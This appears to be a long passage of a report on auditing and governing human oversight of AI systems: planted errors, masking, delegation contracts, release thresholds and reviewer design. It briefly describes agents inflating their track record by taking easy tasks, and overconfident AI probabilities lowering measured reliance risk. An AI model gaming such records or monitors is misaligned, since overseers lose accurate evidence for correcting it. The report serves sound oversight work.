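The result also depends on how much checking the reviewer has time to do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that each contained one wrong figure and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A test that gives staff an hour for work they normally do in ten minutes would not measure how well they review in practice.

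The AI reviewer also checked more figures when the researchers told it that errors were common. If people behave similarly, a test batch full of errors will overstate how carefully they check everyday cases. Spreading the errors out is more realistic but slow. At one planted error per 200 cases, an organisation needs 8,000 cases to plant 40. Someone other than the reviewer has to keep a list of the planted errors, and the software has to stop any of them from going out.

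### Sampling what the system screened out

Reviewers can't catch an error in a case they never receive. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the system screened out 920 people, 40 of them suitable. The employer can estimate that number by drawing a random sample of n rejected files, counting the k suitable ones and calculating

missed cases ≈ 920 × k/n.

A sample of 100 files finds about four of the 40 on average and has about a 1% chance of missing them all. With a sample of 20, that chance rises to about 41%, so finding none is little reassurance. Reading 100 files takes ten hours at six minutes each.

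Four suitable applicants in a sample of 100 give only an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval is about 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly 14 to 90 of the 920 people. Since the system forwarded 60 suitable applicants, it may have found anywhere from 40% to 81% of all the suitable ones. The employer can narrow this range by combining samples from several vacancies, provided the system and the cut-off haven't changed.

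In the advert reviews, AI judges looked for problems in each script. The company could have saved time by asking people about the script only when a judge had flagged something. But human reviewers found script problems in 88 reviews, and the judge had flagged nothing in 60 of them. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore ask people every question on every advert.

The sample should mix rejected files with forwarded ones, because knowing which files the system rejected could influence the reader's judgement. The reader may also share the system's preferences, for example by marking down foreign degrees, and this is harder to fix. The sample measures only disagreement between the system and a person, and either could be wrong about who would do the job well. An employer could learn more by passing a few rejected applicants to interview, without telling the interviewer that the system had rejected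 them, and hiring those who do well.

### Comparing cases around a cut-off

Someone who scores 79.9 is usually much like someone who scores 80.1. If software treats them differently because the cut-off is 80, comparing people just above and just below the cut-off comes close to an experiment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) applies the method to Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write notes that add context to posts. An algorithm scores each note from other users' ratings, and X shows only notes that score above 0.4. The study compares first-time authors whose note scored just above 0.4 with those whose note scored just below. Whether a note this close to the threshold appears is mostly luck, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from publication.

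In an office, the same comparison can measure how far a label influences staff. The influence at the cut-off is

P(decision | just above) − P(decision | just below).

Suppose a bank's screen changes from green to amber when an applicant's estimated chance of default reaches 5%. If officers approve 80% of loans at 4.9% and 60% at 5.1%, the colour change lowers approvals by about 20 percentage points, since the applicants' finances can hardly explain a difference that large.

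When a score only advises people, some cases above the line don't get the action and some below it do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a "fuzzy" version of the method for such cases. Suppose a hospital alert raises the share of patients whom a senior doctor sees within an hour from 30% to 70%, and transfers to intensive care fall from 6% to 5%. Dividing the second change by the first (1/0.4) gives a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of transfer for each extra patient seen within the hour. This estimate is valid only if the alert helps patients solely by bringing the doctor sooner.

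The method is inexpensive because it uses decisions the organisation has already made, but it requires accurate records. In a medical example from Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, guidance typically recommended a scan for blood clots in the lungs when a blood test exceeded 500 nanograms per millilitre, but some hospitals used 460 or 470. An analyst who assumed 500 everywhere would place some patients on the wrong side of their hospital's threshold.

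Hospitals recalculate some risk scores many times during a stay, so an analyst has to choose which one to use. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) considers using each patient's highest score. The highest score correctly identifies who crossed the threshold, but care given after an alert can change later scores, so it may partly reflect the treatment whose effect the analyst wants to measure.

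Staff can also undermine the comparison by adjusting a score to move someone past the cut-off, as Polish clerks may have done when they adjusted profiles to meet people's expectations. An unusual cluster of cases just past the cut-off is a sign that staff may have done this.

Even a clean comparison covers only cases near the cut-off. In the hiring example, the employer could learn from it about applicants ranked around 80th, but not about someone ranked 600th. The comparison also leaves out changes in behaviour that affect everyone. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of students who study harder because a university has raised its admission score. Similarly, applicants who rewrite their résumés to suit the software are responding to it, whichever side of the cut-off they end up on.

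### Weight on advice

When a decision is a number, an organisation can record a person's estimate before and after they see the system's. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate).

If an officer would have lent £30,000 but settles on £36,000 after the system recommends £40,000, the weight given to the recommendation is 0.6. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the system and 1 if the officer adopts its figure.

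In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios after seeing the recommendation. Of those, 95% moved towards it, and they made about half of the suggested change. If 81% of people move halfway, the average shift is about 40%, close to the 37% that Choi and colleagues measured by comparing the two groups. The breakdown is useful because an average weight of 0.4 could also come from 40% of people copying the system and 60% ignoring it, and those two groups would need different help.

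The ratio is unreliable when an officer's first estimate is close to the system's recommendation. An officer who starts at £39,000, sees a recommendation of £40,000 and chooses £42,000 gets a weight of 3, and if the first two figures are equal, the weight is undefined. People may also improve their estimates just by looking again. An officer who spots an arithmetic slip on the second reading will often move towards a sensible recommendation without being influenced by it. A comparison group that gets a second look without advice can separate this effect from the system's influence.

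Asking people for a first estimate also changes the process. They may defend a figure they have written down, so the weight they give the AI's advice could be lower than in ordinary use. And many workflows have no first estimate to record. In the Anthropic trial, for example, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side.

### Masking

People correct some of an AI system's errors before the work goes out, so a company that judges the system by the corrected work may not know how good the system is and can miss a decline in its quality. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem *masking*.

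If the system succeeds on a share s of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the success rate of the finished work is

s + (1 − s)c.

Suppose a system's error rate rises from 4% to 12% while reviewers keep catching three quarters of its errors. The error rate in finished cases then rises from 1% to 3%. Both rates triple, but the change is much harder to detect in finished cases. A monthly check of 100 finished cases would find, on average, one error before the rise and three after it, but even without a rise it would find three or more about 8% of the time. A check of 100 outputs taken before review would find about 4 errors before the rise and 12 after it. Without a rise, it would find 12 or more less than once in 1,000 checks.

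The 97% success rate becomes dangerous when the company uses it to justify less review. If reviewers check only half of the cases, the error rate among released cases rises to 7.5%. A manager who believed the system itself was wrong 3% of the time would not expect this increase.

Azevedo also derives how much review a quality target requires. The share of cases that people must check is at least

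(target − s) / [(1 − s)c].

With a target of 98% and an error rate of 4%, reviewers must check two thirds of the cases. At an error rate of 12%, the formula gives 111%, so the company would miss its target even if reviewers checked every case. To meet the target, the company would need a better system or more effective reviewers.

A rising override rate can show that the AI system has become less accurate even when the finished work doesn't, but only while reviewers stay alert. In the example, the override rate would rise from 3% to 9%. If the reviewers had meanwhile grown tired and caught only a quarter of the errors, the rate would stay at 3%, and 9% of all cases would go out wrong. Testing the reviewers with planted errors would show that their catch rate had fallen.

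Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and a reconstructed software project. The simulations assume that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors and that the AI agents don't adapt to being corrected. In one simulation, basing the system's authority on corrected results gave it 36% too much. That figure depends on the simulation's settings, but corrected results necessarily mask the system's errors whenever people fix them without recording the original results. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction wherever one person or system hands work to another.

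### What an auditor needs from the logs

All of these measures depend on records that an ordinary case file may lack. An auditor would want at least the following.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The system's original output, with the model version and prompt | Measure errors before correction and spot changes after an update |
| Every score and the cut-off in force, including for screened-out cases | Sample rejections and compare cases around the cut-off |
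| The screen as the reviewer saw it, with the order of options, defaults, colours and warnings | Identify what could have influenced the reviewer |
| The times at which the reviewer opened each document, saw the AI output, recorded a view and decided | Check whether the reviewer had a view before seeing the system's |
| The final decision, every edit and any reasons | Calculate override rates and weight on advice |
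| Random assignments, hidden outputs and planted errors | Analyse the tests and keep them apart from ordinary cases |
| Later complaints, appeals, reversals and outcomes | Learn which decisions were wrong |

The order of events can distinguish two approvals that look identical in the file. For example, one credit officer opens the accounts at 10:02, enters a limit of £30,000 at 10:09, sees the system's figure of £40,000 at 10:10 and approves £40,000 at 10:14. Another sees the system's figure of £40,000 at 10:02 and approves it at 10:03 without opening the accounts. The system may have influenced both officers, but only the first log contains an independent judgement to compare with the approved limit.

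An auditor can't reliably recreate the reviewer's screen by running the case again later. The vendor may have updated the model, and many models give different answers to the same prompt. The organisation therefore has to save the output and layout at the time of the review, including any items the reviewer didn't scroll down to.

Viewing times are better at ruling out careful review than at confirming it. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim was too short for careful review, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may only mean that the reviewer was away from the desk. The advert-review software provides somewhat better evidence because it does not accept a review until nearly all of the advert has played and the reviewer has responded to every flag. Even so, a reviewer can let a video play without watching it. If managers used these times to rate individual staff, reviewers would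 have a reason to let videos play unwatched, and the times would become less useful to the auditor.

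## How to decide and record what an AI system may do

An organisation that has measured a system's influence still has to decide how much influence the system should have. A single decision for the whole system, such as letting a billing assistant handle billing because it is accurate, is the simplest approach, but it covers many different steps. One billing case can involve looking up an account, drafting a reply, sending it, updating the record, waiving a fee and noticing that a customer can't pay. These steps share the same screen, data and vocabulary, so good performance on one makes the others look safe.

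Holmström draws on a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used GPT-4. The model made them faster and better at tasks within its ability, but less often correct on a managerial task outside it. Managers can find it hard to tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand.

An average error rate hides differences between types of case. Suppose a system handles 900 invoice queries with 1% errors and 100 disputed fees with 20% errors. A company that looked only at the overall error rate of 2.9% might authorise the system for everything. If employees handled the disputed fees, the system would still handle 90% of the cases and make 9 errors instead of 29.

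### The delegation contract

Holmström proposes that managers write a *delegation contract*, an internal record of what an AI system may do in one workflow, on what evidence, and when it must stop. It isn't a legal agreement. It has six parts, which the article illustrates with first-line billing support.

| Part | Example for billing support |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer standard billing enquiries, rather than "help with customer support" |
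| Permissions | May send a standard invoice-status reply and change a routing code; may not waive fees, alter payment terms, close hardship complaints or make legal statements |
| Evidence | The invoice, the account status, the current approved help article and a successful match with the ledger |
| Escalation triggers | Conflicting or missing records, possible fraud, mention of hardship, a repeated complaint, low confidence or a clash with policy |
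| Autonomy tier | Tier 2 of 3 |
| Recertification | New approval after a change of model, prompt, policy, data source or integration, after an incident, or after a shift in the override rate |

The tiers describe how independently the system acts. At Tier 1 (advisory), it finds the invoice and drafts a reply, which an employee edits and sends. At Tier 2 (conditional automation), it sends a standard invoice-status message itself, but only if the ledger matches, the policy text is approved and no escalation trigger applies. At Tier 3 (delegated execution), it also closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval. People monitor the logs, investigate incidents and can withdraw the system's authority. Even at Tier 3, the system can't waive a charge or change a customer's terms.

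Each move up a tier needs its own evidence. Results from Tier 2 could show that the system reports invoices correctly, but not that it can identify when a customer's problem is solved, which it must do to close a case. Holmström suggests tracking reopened cases and complaints, though neither measure would detect a customer who gave up.

The manager who runs the workflow is responsible for the contract. Technical staff supply the test results, and risk, legal or security staff review the terms. A senior business owner approves the tier before the system can change records or contact customers. The contract also names who may suspend the system and limits the damage it can do, for example by restricting transaction values or customer types.

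Holmström considers a contract unnecessary for brainstorming, editing or one-off drafting if the user substantially reviews the result and gives the system no organisational authority. In practice, a contract is needed when an output can become an organisational action without much human rework. Safety-critical control and irreversible legal or financial actions require further testing and formal controls as well as a contract.

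The exemption may be too generous. Analysts in the Anthropic trial sided with their agent on 86% of methodological choices, even though asking an agent for help with a single report seems like casual use. A company has to check whether users substantially review the output before deciding who needs a contract.

The article is conceptual and has no data on whether companies with delegation contracts make fewer mistakes. The hardest entries in its template are the confidence thresholds and performance limits, and Holmström gives no method for choosing those numbers.

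### Verifiability and reversibility

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), offers a way to choose the tier before anyone has performance data. It lists properties of a task that should affect how much authority an agent receives. Two are especially useful here: how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo the task's effects. Automated tests can check code, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or labour-intensive supervision. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone.

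In billing, a wrong routing code is easy to spot and correct, so the system can reasonably change routing codes on its own. Software can check an invoice-status message against the ledger, but it must do so before the message goes out. A wrongly closed hardship complaint is hard to spot and correct. A reviewer would need to read the customer's history to judge the decision, and by the time anyone reopened the case, the customer might have borrowed money to pay the bill.

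If a result is too subjective or costly to verify, Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting the task until someone can verify each piece. For example, handling a complaint might be split into finding the invoice, comparing it with the ledger, listing the disputed charges and deciding whether to waive them. An employee could keep only the last step, but would depend on the system's list of disputed charges, which might be incomplete.

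Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to earn authority through their track record, with spending caps and compulsory oversight for those not yet trusted. They warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. A company that simply counts successes can inflate the record too, even if the agent isn't gaming it. Ten thousand correct invoice messages are little evidence that an agent can handle disputed fees, so the company has to keep a separate record for each step. The framework is a design proposal, like Holmström's.

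### Choosing a release threshold from expert evaluations

Many systems produce a score that a company could use to decide which outputs go out without review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how to choose the cut-off. In the paper's setting, one model writes an answer and another scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score is below the cut-off, the first model revises the answer, up to a maximum number of rounds. If no answer passes, a human expert does the task.

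The organisation has to choose both the threshold and the round limit. A lower threshold or more rounds will never release fewer answers, but either change can raise or lower the error rate. The scores alone therefore can't identify a safe rule, and the method adds expert judgements in a pilot:

1. The organisation sets a tolerated error rate t, an acceptable chance δ of choosing a rule that exceeds it, and a list of candidate thresholds and round limits.
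2. For each pilot task, software picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert marks each passing answer right or wrong. The pilot ends after a preset number of these evaluations.
3. For each candidate rule, an analyst counts the evaluated answers it would have released (R) and the errors among them (B). The analyst then calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly t, which is P(Binomial(R, t) ≤ B).
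4. The organisation approves a rule only if this chance is small enough. The standard is stricter than δ for most rules, because testing many rules at once gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck.
5. Among the approved rules, the organisation uses the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If it approves none, experts keep all the work.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's true error rate among released answers is at most t. This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but only if future tasks resemble the pilot tasks and both models stay the same.

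Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5% and a δ of 10%. Releasing every answer after ten rounds would have given an error rate of about 11%. They calibrated the method 30 times for each number of evaluations and used 1,000 held-out questions to compare it with simple rules that trust repeated high scores.

| Method | Answers released | Errors among them |
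|---|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1,000 evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 3,000 evaluations | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The extra evaluations helped mostly by letting the method approve one good rule, which was to release the first answer with a perfect score within ten rounds. That rule released 25% of the answers. The method approved it in 3 of 30 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 of 30 with 5,000.

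Testing several thresholds left few evaluations for the one that was eventually selected. Answers reached the two looser thresholds on more than 80% of questions but got a perfect score on only 25%, so roughly one evaluation in eight concerned the selected rule, which required a perfect score. If the organisation had chosen that rule beforehand and tested it alone, 200 evaluations would have given it a better than 95% chance of approval. A company with few experts should therefore test very few thresholds.

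A system also needs fewer evaluations if its error rate is well below the tolerance, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the margin between them. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 evaluations were enough with a margin of five percentage points, but a margin of one point took 16,300. On a harder set of financial questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but the method never approved it with 800 evaluations at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the method approved it in 22 of 30 repetitions.

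Recovering the time experts spend on evaluation can take many tasks. If evaluating an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, and 5,000 evaluations allow a company to automate 24% of the work, the company breaks even after about 21,000 further tasks. A model update before then would void the guarantee, so the company has good reason to ask its vendor how long a version will remain available.

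In the case study, Cho and Sun took the right answers from the benchmark, graded the outputs with software and checked the results against the financial reports with an AI tool's help. A researcher settled the ambiguous cases. An office would rely on a panel of experts instead, and the method treats their marks as correct even though they will miss some errors. The managers in the "AI employee" experiment caught 41% of planted errors. Experts who did no better would record a true error rate of 10% as about 4%, and an organisation using the method could then approve a rule with twice the tolerated error rate. The experts also have to mark the answers before anyone corrects them, or masking will make the system look better than it is.

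### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A threshold from a pilot stays fixed until someone repeats the pilot. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting a system's authority at every decision. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation.

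If the AI recommends lending £40,000, the reference method recommends £30,000 and w is 0.6, the bank lends £36,000. The weight w depends partly on what the bank believes about conditions it can't observe directly, such as whether a downturn has begun. Let Π(i) be the probability it expected for condition i, and q(i) the probability in the AI's new evidence. Its updated belief is

b(i) = q(i)Π(i) / Σ q(j)Π(j),

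where the sum covers all the possible conditions. If the bank expected a 10% chance of a downturn and the AI's evidence puts it at 70%, the belief rises to about 21% (0.07/0.34).

Dixon then calculates the risk of relying on the AI, called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H(1 + D)C.

H measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the previous one, and C is the expected loss. If a downturn causes a loss of 10 units and normal conditions cause none, the rise in its probability from 10% to 21% raises BaR from 0.47 to 1.58. The policy chooses w from a fixed list to maximise long-run value after penalties for ordinary risk, w × BaR, departing from the reference and intervening. A higher BaR therefore favours a lower w, other things being equal.

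This approach needs a trustworthy reference method and a model of how conditions change, and managers have to set a numerical value for every penalty. It also needs recommendations that the organisation can blend. A bank can lend an amount between two recommended sums, but a benefits office can't blend a recommendation to approve a claim with one to refuse it.

The risk formula also has a weakness, because H and therefore BaR fall to zero when the organisation becomes certain of a downturn, however large the expected loss. An AI that supplies overconfident probabilities can therefore reduce the measured risk of relying on it. Dixon reports that changing the AI's separate confidence score left its authority unchanged, but this follows from the design, since the calculation uses the probabilities and not that score. The policy also tracks past reliability, which might catch an overconfident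 system.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets. The policy did best in three of four settings, but on a measure that rewards the kind of caution it was designed for. When the AI was consistently poor, a simple rule that stayed close to the reference did better.

The results on historical market data are less encouraging. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, but the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents this as a test of whether authority follows evidence, not as a test of returns. But organisations give a system more authority in the hope of better decisions, so these results suggest the policy isn't ready to run a real workflow.

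### When a more accurate system weakens human effort

Cho and Sun's method takes the AI model as given, but the choice of model can also change how hard people work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study this. In this version, an AI investigates in place of the principal and learns which project is best with probability E, without effort. An employee learns about the projects with probability e, which takes effort.

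If the AI has the final say, the benefit of a little more effort is (1 − E)b, as in the original model, where b is what the employee gains from their favourite project. If the employee has the final say, the benefit is (1 − βE)b, where β measures how much the employee likes the AI's choice compared with their own. A more capable AI reduces effort in both cases, but usually by less when the employee decides.

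Let the company's ideal project be worth 1 and the employee's favourite be worth α to the company. With the AI in charge, the company expects

E + (1 − E)eα.

In the paper's simplest example, e equals 1 − E. The table shows what happens if α is 0.9.

| AI informed (E) | Employee informed (e) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 44% | 56% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.78 |
| 89% | 11% | 0.90 |
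| 95% | 5% | 0.95 |

This company does worse with a mediocre AI than with no AI, and it only recovers the loss once the AI is informed about 89% of cases. Between 0% and 44%, each improvement in the AI leaves the company worse off. If the best available system falls in that range, the company could do better with a less capable one.

The example is extreme, because the employee knows everything when working alone and reduces effort one for one as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always helps if effort responds weakly enough, or if the employee's aims differ enough from the company's. They have no data on how strongly real employees respond. Huang and colleagues reach a similar result by modelling the cost of checking, which makes the concern more plausible but doesn't measure it.

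The model even allows for an "antagonistic" AI, biased against the employee's preferences so that the employee works harder to avoid its choice. In a hiring example from Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an unbiased AI might provoke a biased manager into reading every application to argue for a candidate who resembles the manager. That effort would work against the employer's aim of reducing bias. Letting the AI overrule the manager would avoid this but leave the manager unmotivated.

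Deliberately choosing a worse system is hard to defend when its errors harm outsiders. A bank that installed a weaker credit model to keep its officers alert would wrongly refuse more applicants if the officers did not respond as predicted. The result is more practical for recertification. After an upgrade, the company should retest the finished work of staff and AI together, because testing the new model alone would miss any drop in the staff's effort.

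### What would make a contract bind

A busy manager could fill in Holmström's contract template, collect the signatures and never open it again. Holmström replies that casual uses need no contract, so contracts are "not a universal paperwork burden". That exemption limits the number of contracts but doesn't make anyone follow them. A company with 200 contracts and quarterly renewals would have 800 renewals a year, or more than three every working day, and the people approving them could easily start doing so without reading them.

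Tomašev and colleagues suggest a minimum level of complexity, below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the formal process. A company could apply this idea by writing contracts only for steps that change records, move money or reach outsiders. With fewer renewals to consider, it would have more time for each.

A prohibition works best if software enforces it. If the billing system's login can't waive fees, nobody has to remember that the contract forbids it. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent access only for the length of the task. An agent that delegates part of the work should pass on only the access that part needs. They also recommend having software cancel an agent's permissions when its reliability drops or its behaviour looks suspicious.

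If an AI system's permission has an expiry date, the work returns to employees unless someone renews the permission, whereas an open-ended permission continues when a manager does nothing. The expiry date puts pressure on the manager only if employees can still do the work, because a company that has dismissed them all will renew the permission whatever the evidence shows. Renewal should also require new results, such as the error rate in a fresh sample of uncorrected outputs, since a signature alone is easy to give.

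Automatic suspension needs an error threshold that managers agree on in advance. Suppose a system normally makes errors in 4% of cases, and staff check 100 uncorrected outputs a month. If the company suspends the system whenever they find eight or more errors, it has about a 92% chance of catching a rise to 12% at the first monthly check. About once every 21 months, it will also suspend a system whose error rate is still 4%. Managers can decide more easily whether that is acceptable before a suspension has stopped the work.

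A pilot in Utah combines several of these features. Doctronic's AI system handles routine prescription renewals under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The system may not handle controlled substances, change treatment plans or start new prescriptions, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

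The permission also has a time limit and stages. Healthesystems reports that the pilot runs for 12 months. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy, and those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Doctronic must report monthly during the first stage, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. Some of the disagreements may have been minor.

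Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to ACDIS, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians still review every recommendation in the first stage. That reply doesn't cover the second stage, when physicians review renewals after they have gone out. If each of the next 1,000 patients made one request and the disagreement rate stayed the same, about 65 would receive a renewal that a physician later disagreed with. To prevent this, the pilot would have to stay below a maximum rate of serious disagreement, as well as reach 250 patients, before moving to the second stage.

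## How to design the human review

A delegation contract can require a person to review an AI system's output, but the review improves accuracy only if the person and the system together do better than the system alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is what most organisations mean by human review.

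Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task (a gain of 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (a loss of 0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as systems improve, because the AI will be better than people at more tasks.

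The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* points out, which gave some early reason to think the loss might disappear. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a loss again in a newer and almost entirely separate set of studies, all on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. AI agents selected these papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors.

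The 2026 analysis also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned separate parts in advance.

### The MIT fact-checking experiment

An organisation can also divide the work by case, with software deciding some cases and people deciding the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to make this division and then tested it in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were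 true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with x on the screen. They could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Software that simply follows the AI is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so a person should decide the case only when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

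At x = 0.5, the software would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the software, even though they could see its estimate. The best policy was therefore to let the software decide those statements and have people decide the rest with its estimate in view.

In the second stage, each new participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI alone, which the researchers calculated from its estimates. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

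| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Software when the AI is confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Software when the AI is confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Software always | 73.3% | None |
| People always, with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People always, with the AI's exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
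| People always, without its estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

When people reviewed every statement with the AI's help, they spent 45 seconds on each and did slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI raised accuracy above the AI's and cut the time people spent by more than half. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made no detectable difference to accuracy.

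The reviewers' main fault was overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reviewers gave the AI's figure about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. A review design that made these reviewers more sceptical of the AI would probably have reduced their accuracy further.

An organisation could copy the method if it has records of what staff decided when they could see the AI's score, and reliable evidence of the right answers. It shouldn't copy the cut-offs. The policy lets software decide a statement that the AI rates as 70% likely to be true, although the software will be wrong on 30% of such statements. That may be acceptable for trivia, where people do no better, but a benefits office could hardly justify refusing claims with that error rate. The policy also treats accepting a false statement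 and rejecting a true one as equally bad. It would make sense to send more cases to people if the reviewers are experts, and fewer if the AI is more accurate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest change is to ask reviewers for their judgement before they see the AI's, because an early suggestion can mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

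Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgement. In the first of two experiments, 150 Spanish adults read witness testimony in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Across the experiments, the incorrect assessment reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before giving their own judgement. The researchers modelled the task on the RisCanvi software, whose users confirm or modify its rating and never have to state a view of their own.

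That test focused on the AI's error, so it provides little evidence on whether people who judge first also resist good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Tool to Teammate*. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis of written cases. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference could easily be chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.026).

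The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who anchored on its answer had a good starting point. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects people from bad advice, but it can also make them hold on to their own mistakes. Even so, the AI's second opinion raised doctors' scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In the AI-second group, it received the case, the doctor's answers and an instruction to analyse the case independently first. Its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any doctor's answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the AI on the case alone and hold back its answer until the doctor has finished.

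Judging a case before seeing the AI's output took about a minute longer (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and unlikely to be due to chance. Judging first also doesn't remove the AI's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that when pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells with AI support, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own independent estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence.

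### Making the reviewer stop and think

Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to click to see its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to answer first and could then revise. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

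When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who picked its ingredient from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who picked the right one from 8% to 27%. Among people with no AI, 49% picked the right ingredient on the same questions. The three designs worked about equally well. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary display, but still preferred them to having no AI.

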